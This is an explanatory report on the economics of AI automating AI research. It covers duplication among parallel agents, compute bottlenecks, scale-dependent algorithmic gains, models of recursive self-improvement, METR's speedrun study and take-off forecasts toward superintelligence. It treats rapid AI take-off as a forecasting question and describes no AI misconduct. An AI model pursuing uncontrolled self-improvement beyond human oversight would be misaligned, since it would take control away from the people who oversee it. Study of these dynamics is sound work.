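Nathan Lambert thinks similar models propose similar ideas, so agents may also duplicate work. He writes in Interconnects that a company may have 10,000 remote workers in a data centre but will find it nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem.

Agents that choose ideas independently repeat more of each other's work as their number grows. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will try between nine and ten different ideas on average, but 100 agents will try only 63. With a shared list of claimed ideas, 100 agents could try all 100. Now suppose that half the ideas never occur to any agent because all the agents have the same training. Then 100 agents will try about 43 ideas without a list and 50 with one. Only more varied agents could find the other 50.

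Lambert also argues that supervision is a limit. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but he doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to meet the same problem soon. This prediction is less certain, since managers can have managers, and large companies already divide work among far more than 400 people.

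*AgentRxiv* (2025) tested duplication on a small scale by comparing one automated laboratory with three that ran in parallel, each of which wrote 40 papers. The three together reached performance milestones sooner, but they cost $279.60, against $92 for the single laboratory, and some of their work was redundant. Three laboratories are too few to reveal a ceiling, but the result fits a λ between 0 and 1.

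Separate organisations duplicate work too. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that research groups risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel, and advises researchers to work out which advances will happen without them. Human scientists have always duplicated work, so historical estimates of λ already reflect it. Lambert's objection is a reason to lower those estimates only if AI agents repeat one another's work more than people do, or if duplication grows with a much larger workforce.

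### What could raise or bypass the ceiling

Trammell also lists several reasons why automation could speed up research despite these limits. One is that moving from human to machine researchers could raise the ceiling substantially, though only once. The effect depends on how high the new ceiling is relative to the initial workforce. If it were a thousand times as high, then with r = 1.4 and no other limits, A could rise a thousandfold before reaching it, and progress would accelerate throughout. If the ceiling then stayed fixed, each further doubling of A would take 64% longer than the last. If the initial workforce were already above the ceiling, as it might be with 20 million agents, adding copies would not help.

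Automated researchers might also become more varied than human ones. Trammell agrees with Lambert that they are much less varied today, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But artificial networks are far easier to change than brains, so he expects further training to eventually produce more diverse teams. He adds that automated researchers presumably won't leave to found rival companies, which some economic models suggest would help technological progress a great deal.

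The most important item on his list is that each AI researcher can become more capable. A researcher who chooses better experiments makes more progress with each one, so a team needs fewer rounds and fewer parallel attempts and can avoid the ceiling without raising it.

*TasteVal* (2026) measured this ability, often called research taste, against human experts. It estimates that the progress AI gets from a given amount of experimental compute doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for a take-off model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, imply a doubling roughly every 8 points. When *TasteVal* used its own estimate in the model instead, the share of simulations in which better taste alone produced ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%.

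This result is evidence that adding agents is not the only route to an explosion. But it depends on the measured trend continuing well beyond current models, and on an assumption about the parts of research taste that *TasteVal* did not test. An AI can also get better at choosing among familiar experiments without getting better at thinking of new ones.

### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell calls the strength of these limits an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. One candidate problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible. The experimenters would look for the point where extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, then measure how far that point moves with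 better coordination tools.

Each group would have to start from the same version of the program. Otherwise a later group would face a harder problem, and its results would reflect both the limits on parallel work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment yet, though several results come from the same contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published two months before Trammell's proposal, describes two AI agents that worked for about two weeks and did roughly 10,000 training runs. The better one reached the target in 2,930 training steps, against a human record of 2,990. People had already improved the program many times, and Prime Intellect did not compare different numbers of agents, so a 2% gain from 10,000 runs does not necessarily indicate diminishing returns.

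METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, proposed in July 2026 to find the budget at which human researchers become more cost-effective than AI agents. It estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A curve of progress against spending could include the effect of adding agents, but it wouldn't separate that effect from those of longer runs and more experiments per agent.

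In the paper behind his article, Trammell also suggests studying the contest's past improvements. Different agents could have found them at the same time if they work independently, but researchers probably had to find them in order if one works only after another is in place. A METR (2026) analysis sorts the records by how much expertise they needed and whether the idea was invented for the contest, adapted or imported. An imported technique was available to everyone at once, but it may have helped only because of earlier changes to the program. To find out, someone would have to add the improvements in different orders and measure how much each one's benefit changes.

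## Experiments that cost more as models grow

Even if a company could keep millions of AI researchers usefully busy, they would still need compute to test their ideas. Some of these tests have to be large, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods help large models but not small ones. Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, although this kind of training became very important for much larger models.

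As companies train larger models, a convincing test takes more compute. Suppose a company tests each idea with a tenth of the compute of its largest training run, and has enough compute for 90 such tests. If its next model takes five times as much compute and its compute for research only triples, it can run 54 tests. If it has also doubled its research staff, each researcher gets less than a third as many tests as before.

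Experiments already take up much of the compute that AI companies buy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They found similar patterns at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (12.3% on final runs) and MiniMax (22.6%). Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably lower than their share of spending.

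The final training run does not always grow from one generation to the next. GPT-5's used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

### How far labour can replace experiments

Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas earlier and learn more from small runs, so labour can partly substitute for experimental compute. But if every good idea eventually needs a large run, labour and compute are complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other.

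Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Research effort is then

R = (s × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

L is labour and K is experimental compute, both measured relative to their starting levels, and s is labour's initial share of the input. When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = L^s × K^(1−s), the Cobb-Douglas case. The table shows what happens if compute stays fixed and labour makes up a third of the input, roughly its share of OpenAI's research costs.

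| Rise in labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.43 times |
| 100-fold | 16 times | 4.6 times | 1.49 times |
| 1,000-fold | 126 times | 10 times | 1.50 times |

If σ = 0.5, adding labour can raise research effort by at most half. If σ = 1, there is no limit, but a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies effort by only 4.6.

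Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for fully automated research on fixed chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r above 1, the usual threshold. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share, which comes to 3 in this example. An r of 2.1, which follows from Ho's central guess for efficiency if effort triples each year, would pass the first threshold but not the second. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

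Some models of an intelligence explosion leave out this constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, examines when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves experimental compute to future research. Humans do a falling share of the tasks in its model, but that would not remove a shortage of experiments.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they looked at how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response.

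Their baseline version counts research compute directly and gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The other version counts near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

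The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Labour's share of research costs declined in both versions. In the baseline, companies therefore shifted their spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. In the other version, they shifted it towards an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

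Whitfill and Wu leave the question open. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. However, the baseline has better data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The frontier version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they concede that its estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. The size of the ratio matters less than whether it changed. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, but a constant ratio of nine would give the same σ as a constant ratio of a third.

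They report that several alternative calculations gave qualitatively similar results. But one of these, which calculated compute prices differently, reduced the baseline σ to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is too close to 1 to tell which side of the threshold σ is on, so even the more optimistic version doesn't firmly establish that labour can replace compute.

The data also come from a decade in which compute per employee rose enormously. Automated research would lower that ratio by adding a great deal of labour and little compute. The formula assumes that σ is the same in both directions, but companies that know how to use abundant compute may not know how to use abundant labour.

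Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, also call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the teams' progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

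### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Progress may also depend on the size of training runs. Ho's 2024 study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which improvements had produced this gain.

Researchers removed modern components from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the components and the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older network design, made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Measured in doublings, the combined gain was about a third smaller than expected. This is direct, small-scale evidence that improvements can interfere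 with one another.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. They were 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTMs at reaching a modest prediction target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a stricter one. Removing the components that researchers had added since 2017 barely changed how transformers scaled, so those components seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

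They also calculated the benefit of a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Researchers published one rule in 2020 and a correction in 2022 that matters more for larger models.

Extending these trends to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the corrected rule contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. For a training run about a million times smaller, the gain since 2012 may have been only about 20 times.

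If this is right, measured efficiency can rise without any new discoveries, because companies use existing methods in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models with the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Estimates of r would then be too high, because they are calculated as if researchers had produced such gains. For this reason, Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely, but he doesn't think the bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out.

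A serious weakness of the evidence is that it relies on extrapolating trends a long way. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, while the conclusions concern models trained with about 100,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent improvements still explain most of the gain if the difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. But they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, and they ran no experiments on training data. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

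### If compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple equations to show why dependence on scale matters. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms can then raise capability without limit, even if T never changes. As an extreme alternative, they consider

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing. If T then doubles to 200, capability can reach 40,000. If progress worked this way, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for more chips to use them.

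But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people have little reason to look for an algorithm that is too expensive to run, and no way to check that it works. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

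The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which gives this reply some support. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and its performance is modest by current standards, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor ever larger training runs can explain the gain. But better data may explain part of it, and matching an old model with less compute is easier than surpassing the best current model without using more compute.

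### Slower compute growth and time horizons

Compute could also keep growing, but more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute grew at a steady exponential rate.

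In one model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth eventually halves time horizon growth.

This requires a given percentage rise in compute to lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. The relationship held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it weakened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't regard two families as decisive.

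They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth has slowed. The dates depend on the seven-month doubling time, and a faster trend would bring them forward.

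The forecast estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress if compute is the bottleneck, but it doesn't test whether it is. The main model assumes that human and AI labour play no role in improving algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. If labour does matter and AI supplies much more of it, the delays should be shorter.

Compute growth at OpenAI had not slowed by 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But Epoch AI also argues that continued scaling would require the world to build AI computing capacity ever faster, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

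### What could make tests cheaper

A shortage of experiments can slow research even if the field is no more complex than before. Researchers may have plenty of good ideas and lack only the compute to test them. This shortage is easier to fix than growing complexity, at least in principle, because anything that lowers the price of a test helps.

Cheaper chips lower the price of a frontier-sized experiment only if companies don't use the savings to train larger models. If the same money buys twice as much compute and the largest training run also doubles, the company can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu argue that more efficient algorithms don't help either, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model equally. If the stock of chips were fixed, training runs would eventually stop growing too. The number of frontier-sized experiments would then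 level off instead of falling, but it would not keep up with a growing AI workforce.

Better predictions from small experiments could help much more. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably showed what would happen at full size, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the tests they need keep shrinking as the number of researchers grows.

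Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the most valuable methods may look unimpressive in small tests, or even make small models worse. Yet they detected that the transformers' advantage grows with size by comparing several models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A company could screen new designs the same way, but it would still need some large runs to learn how often the trends continue at larger sizes.

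## Accelerations that end: exhausted improvements and the length of each cycle

With a constant r, the research equation allows fully automated research on fixed chips to speed up or slow down, but not to do one after the other. In a real field, though, AI systems might speed up AI research for a few years and use up the improvements they can find, after which research would slow down until a new idea or a better model gave them more to work on. One example is the growth spurt in Cunningham and colleagues' two-part model, which ends when the part that AI cannot improve holds back the rest.

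### Improvements within an agent's reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research on an algorithm to picking apples. Each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach the whole tree but pick slowly. Agents pick faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

q × e^(−pP − gG) + (1 − q) × e^(−pP)

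Here q is the share of apples within the agents' reach, P and G are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and g are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and search ten times as fast per dollar as people do (p = 0.1 and g = 1, with spending in millions of dollars).

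| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25% | 10% |
| $2 million | 35% | 18% |
| $5 million | 40% | 39% |
| $10 million | 40% | 63% |

A company with a large budget should start with agents and switch to people after about $1.8 million, when an extra dollar buys the same progress from either. By then the agents have found a third of the apples. Finding that many with people alone would have cost about $4 million. After the switch, each million spent on people finds about 10% of the remaining apples, the same share as without the agents, so the agents have given the company a head start but haven't sped up its later research.

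Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to come in jumps, because each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't. They think overall progress may still look smooth, because companies release models often, human discoveries make new improvements available to the agents, and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

Andrej Karpathy's agents tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20, mostly small adjustments, that worked together to cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, invented Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters. It cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that an agent in early 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month.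 A second run would add less, because the first will have used up most of the easy improvements.

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that returns fall steeply because agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so spending more would turn failure into success on few tasks. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that did post-training research from start to finish for about $12,000. Once the agents could run the experiments smoothly, the clearest limit was the diversity of their ideas.

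This is evidence about agents that cannot yet do all of the research. If they could reach the whole tree, q would be 1, the second term would vanish, and their returns would fall no faster than people's. The steep decline could therefore disappear as agents improve. Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion begin only once AI can do all the research, so flattening returns in 2026 don't contradict them, nor would impressive results from agents with limited reach confirm them. Tests of these agents are more useful for tracking how quickly their reach is growing.

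In a second version of the model, each improvement also extends the reach of the next generation. Suppose agents gain a centimetre of reach, and the apples in that centimetre give their successors another 1.2 centimetres. The gains then grow with each generation, without human help. If the apples yield only 0.8 centimetres, the gains shrink, and all the later generations together add just four centimetres. The outcome depends on how densely apples hang just above the agents' current reach, so research could accelerate through a dense part of the tree and stall at a sparse one.

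### What $10,000 of agent research bought

In its July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. To find it, METR plots the agent's progress against the money spent, including on experiments, and looks for the point where people would have made the same progress for the same money.

METR estimated the human labor from interviews with two leading contributors and from an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. The contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%. METR settled on 16 hours per 1% gain, which at $150 an hour is roughly the $2,500 mentioned earlier.

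METR then ran six AI models, each with access to 32 GPUs and a budget of up to $10,000. They started from a March 2026 version of the program, which took about 86 seconds to train the small model. Because training times vary by chance, METR repeated the training runs behind every claimed improvement more than 40 times.

The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. METR puts the total human effort behind the speedrun at about $250,000. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged roughly 70% of these two models' ideas good enough to adopt, but described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

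The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, so the 1.5% gain is the more robust result. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400.

METR's agents spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, probably inefficiently, because the software that ran them gave them constant access to so many chips. METR doubts that better software would have raised the final gains much. *Prime Agent* (2026) offers some support. In its multi-day runs on a related version of the contest, changing the software around each of three models made little difference compared with random variation.

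The choice of model may matter more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports results for newer models on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Fable 5 reduced the number of steps to 3,010 in 24 hours and reached its best result, 2,726, after almost nine days. Opus 4.8 got to 3,180 in 24 hours and reached its best result, 3,018, after three days. The apple-picking model predicts such results if newer agents can reach higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports rapid improvement, and adds that the abilities are getting harder to measure.

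METR's starting program also contained some improvements that agents had already made, which would leave fewer for the next agents to find. But the contest may make agents look more capable than they are, because it has a single clear target and a training run takes less than two minutes. An earlier METR note warns that training such a small model may have little in common with training one of more than 100 billion parameters. Neither result covers people and agents working together, which is how most AI research happens.

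Early in the contest, a 1% gain by human contributors cost only about $200, because they could import techniques that others had already developed. Once they had used most of these, the cost rose to about $2,500. It then stayed roughly level while training time halved. This implies that β was near zero over that range, meaning that the remaining ideas did not become steadily harder to find. METR doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range, and its estimates of the hours people worked are rough.

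### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows when each case leads to more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = gain from AI help × fraction that survives ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Some of this gain never reaches the next system, for instance because a result fails evaluation or nobody integrates it. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as AI improves. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 6%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and the same improvement makes further research 2% less productive. The reproduction number is then 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Improvements amplify from one cycle to the next if this number is above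 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

If AI does all the research on fixed chips, nothing is lost on the way, and both gain and hardening stay constant, the reproduction number is λ ÷ β, which is r. Burtsev's model is more useful when these quantities change. He measures AI capability by x, on a scale where 0 is the present and 1 is the most the current research paradigm can achieve. Without AI's help, research productivity falls in proportion to (1−x)^h, so hardening is h ÷ (1−x). (Burtsev calls this exponent β, but it is not the β in the research equation.) He sets h at 2, which makes hardening 2 ÷ (1−x).

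The table shows what follows if the gain that survives is always 6. The speeds come from Burtsev's equation without any delay between cycles.

| Capability, x | Hardening | Reproduction number | Speed of progress, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.67 | 6 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Progress slows after amplification ends at about x = 0.67, but at x = 0.8 it is still almost five times as fast as at the start, and it doesn't fall below its original speed until about x = 0.94. Someone who correctly predicted that the acceleration would end could still be badly wrong about how much AI would improve first.

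Burtsev's own scenarios include a six-month delay and assume that only half the gain remains at first, with the share rising towards 100% as AI improves. With a potential gain of 6, the reproduction number therefore starts at 1.5 instead of 3, peaks at about 2.1, and still falls below 1 at about x = 0.67. That is between the points where he places human-level AI (x = 0.5) and superintelligence (x = 0.8).

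| Potential gain from AI help | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AI's help still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. Rapid progress therefore does not prove amplification. More money or chips can also speed up research without changing the reproduction number.

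All these values are illustrative. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys in which experts' median date for human-level AI is around 2050. Those experts may already have allowed for AI's help with research, in which case the scenarios count some of that help twice. Nobody has measured the gain or the hardening directly or knows how far away the limit of the current paradigm is.

A new paradigm could also raise that limit. If a discovery at x = 0.8 doubled the maximum from 1 to 2, hardening would drop from 10 to about 1.7 and the reproduction number would rise from 0.6 to 3.6. Progress could then accelerate again until x reached about 1.67. So a slowdown within one paradigm is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, unless new paradigms are becoming harder to find. The model does not specify how often new paradigms arrive.

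### The length of each cycle

A better AI system speeds up research only after people or other systems have built, tested and deployed it. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits how fast improvements can compound. With a reproduction number of 3 and a six-month cycle, a small extra gain can at most triple every six months, or grow ninefold in a year. More research effort can bring growth closer to this limit but not past it. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise the limit to 81-fold a year. Burtsev notes that other constraints may apply sooner, such as Trammell's limit on dividing up research.

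Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes the "generation time". In the continuous research equation, growth faster than exponential always makes A infinite at a finite date (a vertical asymptote), which was 67 months away in the earlier r = 1.4 example. But if every generation takes at least a week, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can never become infinite, however quickly the gains grow.

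Growth can still be faster than exponential. If capability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it grows about 310-fold in a year without approaching an asymptote. Forethought considers this more likely than growth with an asymptote, which requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations took 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, halving each time, infinitely many would fit into four years. If the nth generation instead took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time would grow without limit, even though generation times would still shrink towards zero.

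Forethought doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but these changes probably stop helping soon unless the underlying model also improves. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

If generation times stop shrinking but each generation still improves AI by the same proportion, growth settles at a fast exponential rate. For example, if each generation doubles A and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth accelerates from twofold to about 4,000-fold a year and then holds steady. Progress slows only if the improvement from each generation also shrinks, as it does when AI approaches the limit in Burtsev's model. Forethought expects a period of very fast but steady growth before AI levels off.

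This makes it hard to tell from early data how far an acceleration will go. Forethought warns that measuring returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times change later. It suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A company could have a high r and still face a firm limit on how quickly it can move from one generation to the next.

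### Laboratories that speed each other up

Improvements also spread between laboratories through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can amplify improvements together even if none could alone. For example, three laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and gain 0.2 from each of the other two have a combined number of 1.1. The mathematics is the same as for software and chips that improve each other.

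In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share freely go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, although each has a reproduction number below 1 and they put in 20% less effort than the reference case. Three laboratories that share less take 6.1 years, even though the leader's own reproduction number starts at exactly 1 and their cycles are shorter. These values are also illustrative, and sharing helps only if the laboratories make different discoveries.

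A company's own feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration while the field as a whole was accelerating. But if competition made laboratories more secretive, the field's reproduction number could fall below 1 even if ideas were no harder to find and AI was just as useful to each laboratory.

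## How take-off forecasts represent rising difficulty

Most well-known forecasts of a rapid take-off include the growing difficulty of research, often through the same research equation that economists use, although people who expect a slowdown sometimes assume the forecasts ignore it. The forecasters predict fast progress because they expect AI's contribution to research to grow faster than the difficulty. The main exception is a model published alongside *AI 2027*, whose developers later found that they had neglected diminishing returns.

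The headline numbers are hard to compare because the forecasts cover different periods. Some start when AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, and others when it can do all the coding at an AI company.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson presented an early take-off model, built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumed that AI capability rises with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

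Rising difficulty affects how fast the field can cross that gap. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* sets r at 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, so each doubling of a chip's performance per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before, and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 74% more.

The chip figure, which Forethought also cites, is based on decades of data. The data for 2008 to 2018 give an r of only 4.3, and Davidson's model lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits. There is much less evidence for the software figure. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, halved every 16 months, while research inputs grew by 20% to 42% a year depending on the subfield. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs gives an r between 1.2 and 2.6, so 1.25 is a cautious choice.

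The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an example of how AI labour could outweigh rising research difficulty. In the example, 20,000 researchers now double software efficiency every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, the next doubling might take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But the chips that trained such a system could run about 100 million copies of it. The copies would finish in about two weeks if they could divide the work perfectly, and the example's estimate is a month.

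The result depends heavily on that division of labour. The workforce in the example has grown 5,000-fold, but if λ is 0.5, it works only 71 times as fast. A doubling that has become a hundred times harder would then take almost three years, longer than a doubling took before AI took over.

Astral Codex Ten tried different settings in the model's interactive version and found it hard to remove the explosion. It disappeared if extra researchers working in parallel added very little, or if AI labour could hardly make up for other missing inputs. According to the blog, these settings did not match what economists observe, though 100 million disembodied workers would be an unusual situation. A preset labelled "conservative" also removed the explosion.

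Davidson gave a probability of about 15% that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year, and about 60% that it would take less than five years. The time required depends heavily on the size of the gap in effective compute, as well as on how fast effective compute grows. A 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years to cross if effective compute grows fivefold a year, but two years if it grows a hundredfold a year. He expected the next stage, from AI that matches professionals at everything to superintelligence, to take less than a year. That stage is closer to what take-off means in the rest of this debate.

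With Davidson's settings, the model, which includes rising difficulty, predicted human-level AI in about 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, reports that newer data moves the prediction earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Difficulty measured in years of human work

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published in April 2025, represents the difficulty of each step towards superintelligence as the number of years people would need to complete it without help from AI or extra compute. It estimates that number for each step, then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

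The durations in the table come from a simplified calculation that assumes the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of progress.

| Step | Time people would need unaided | Speed-up from AI | Resulting duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | About 5 years | 5 to 25 times | 6 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
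| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

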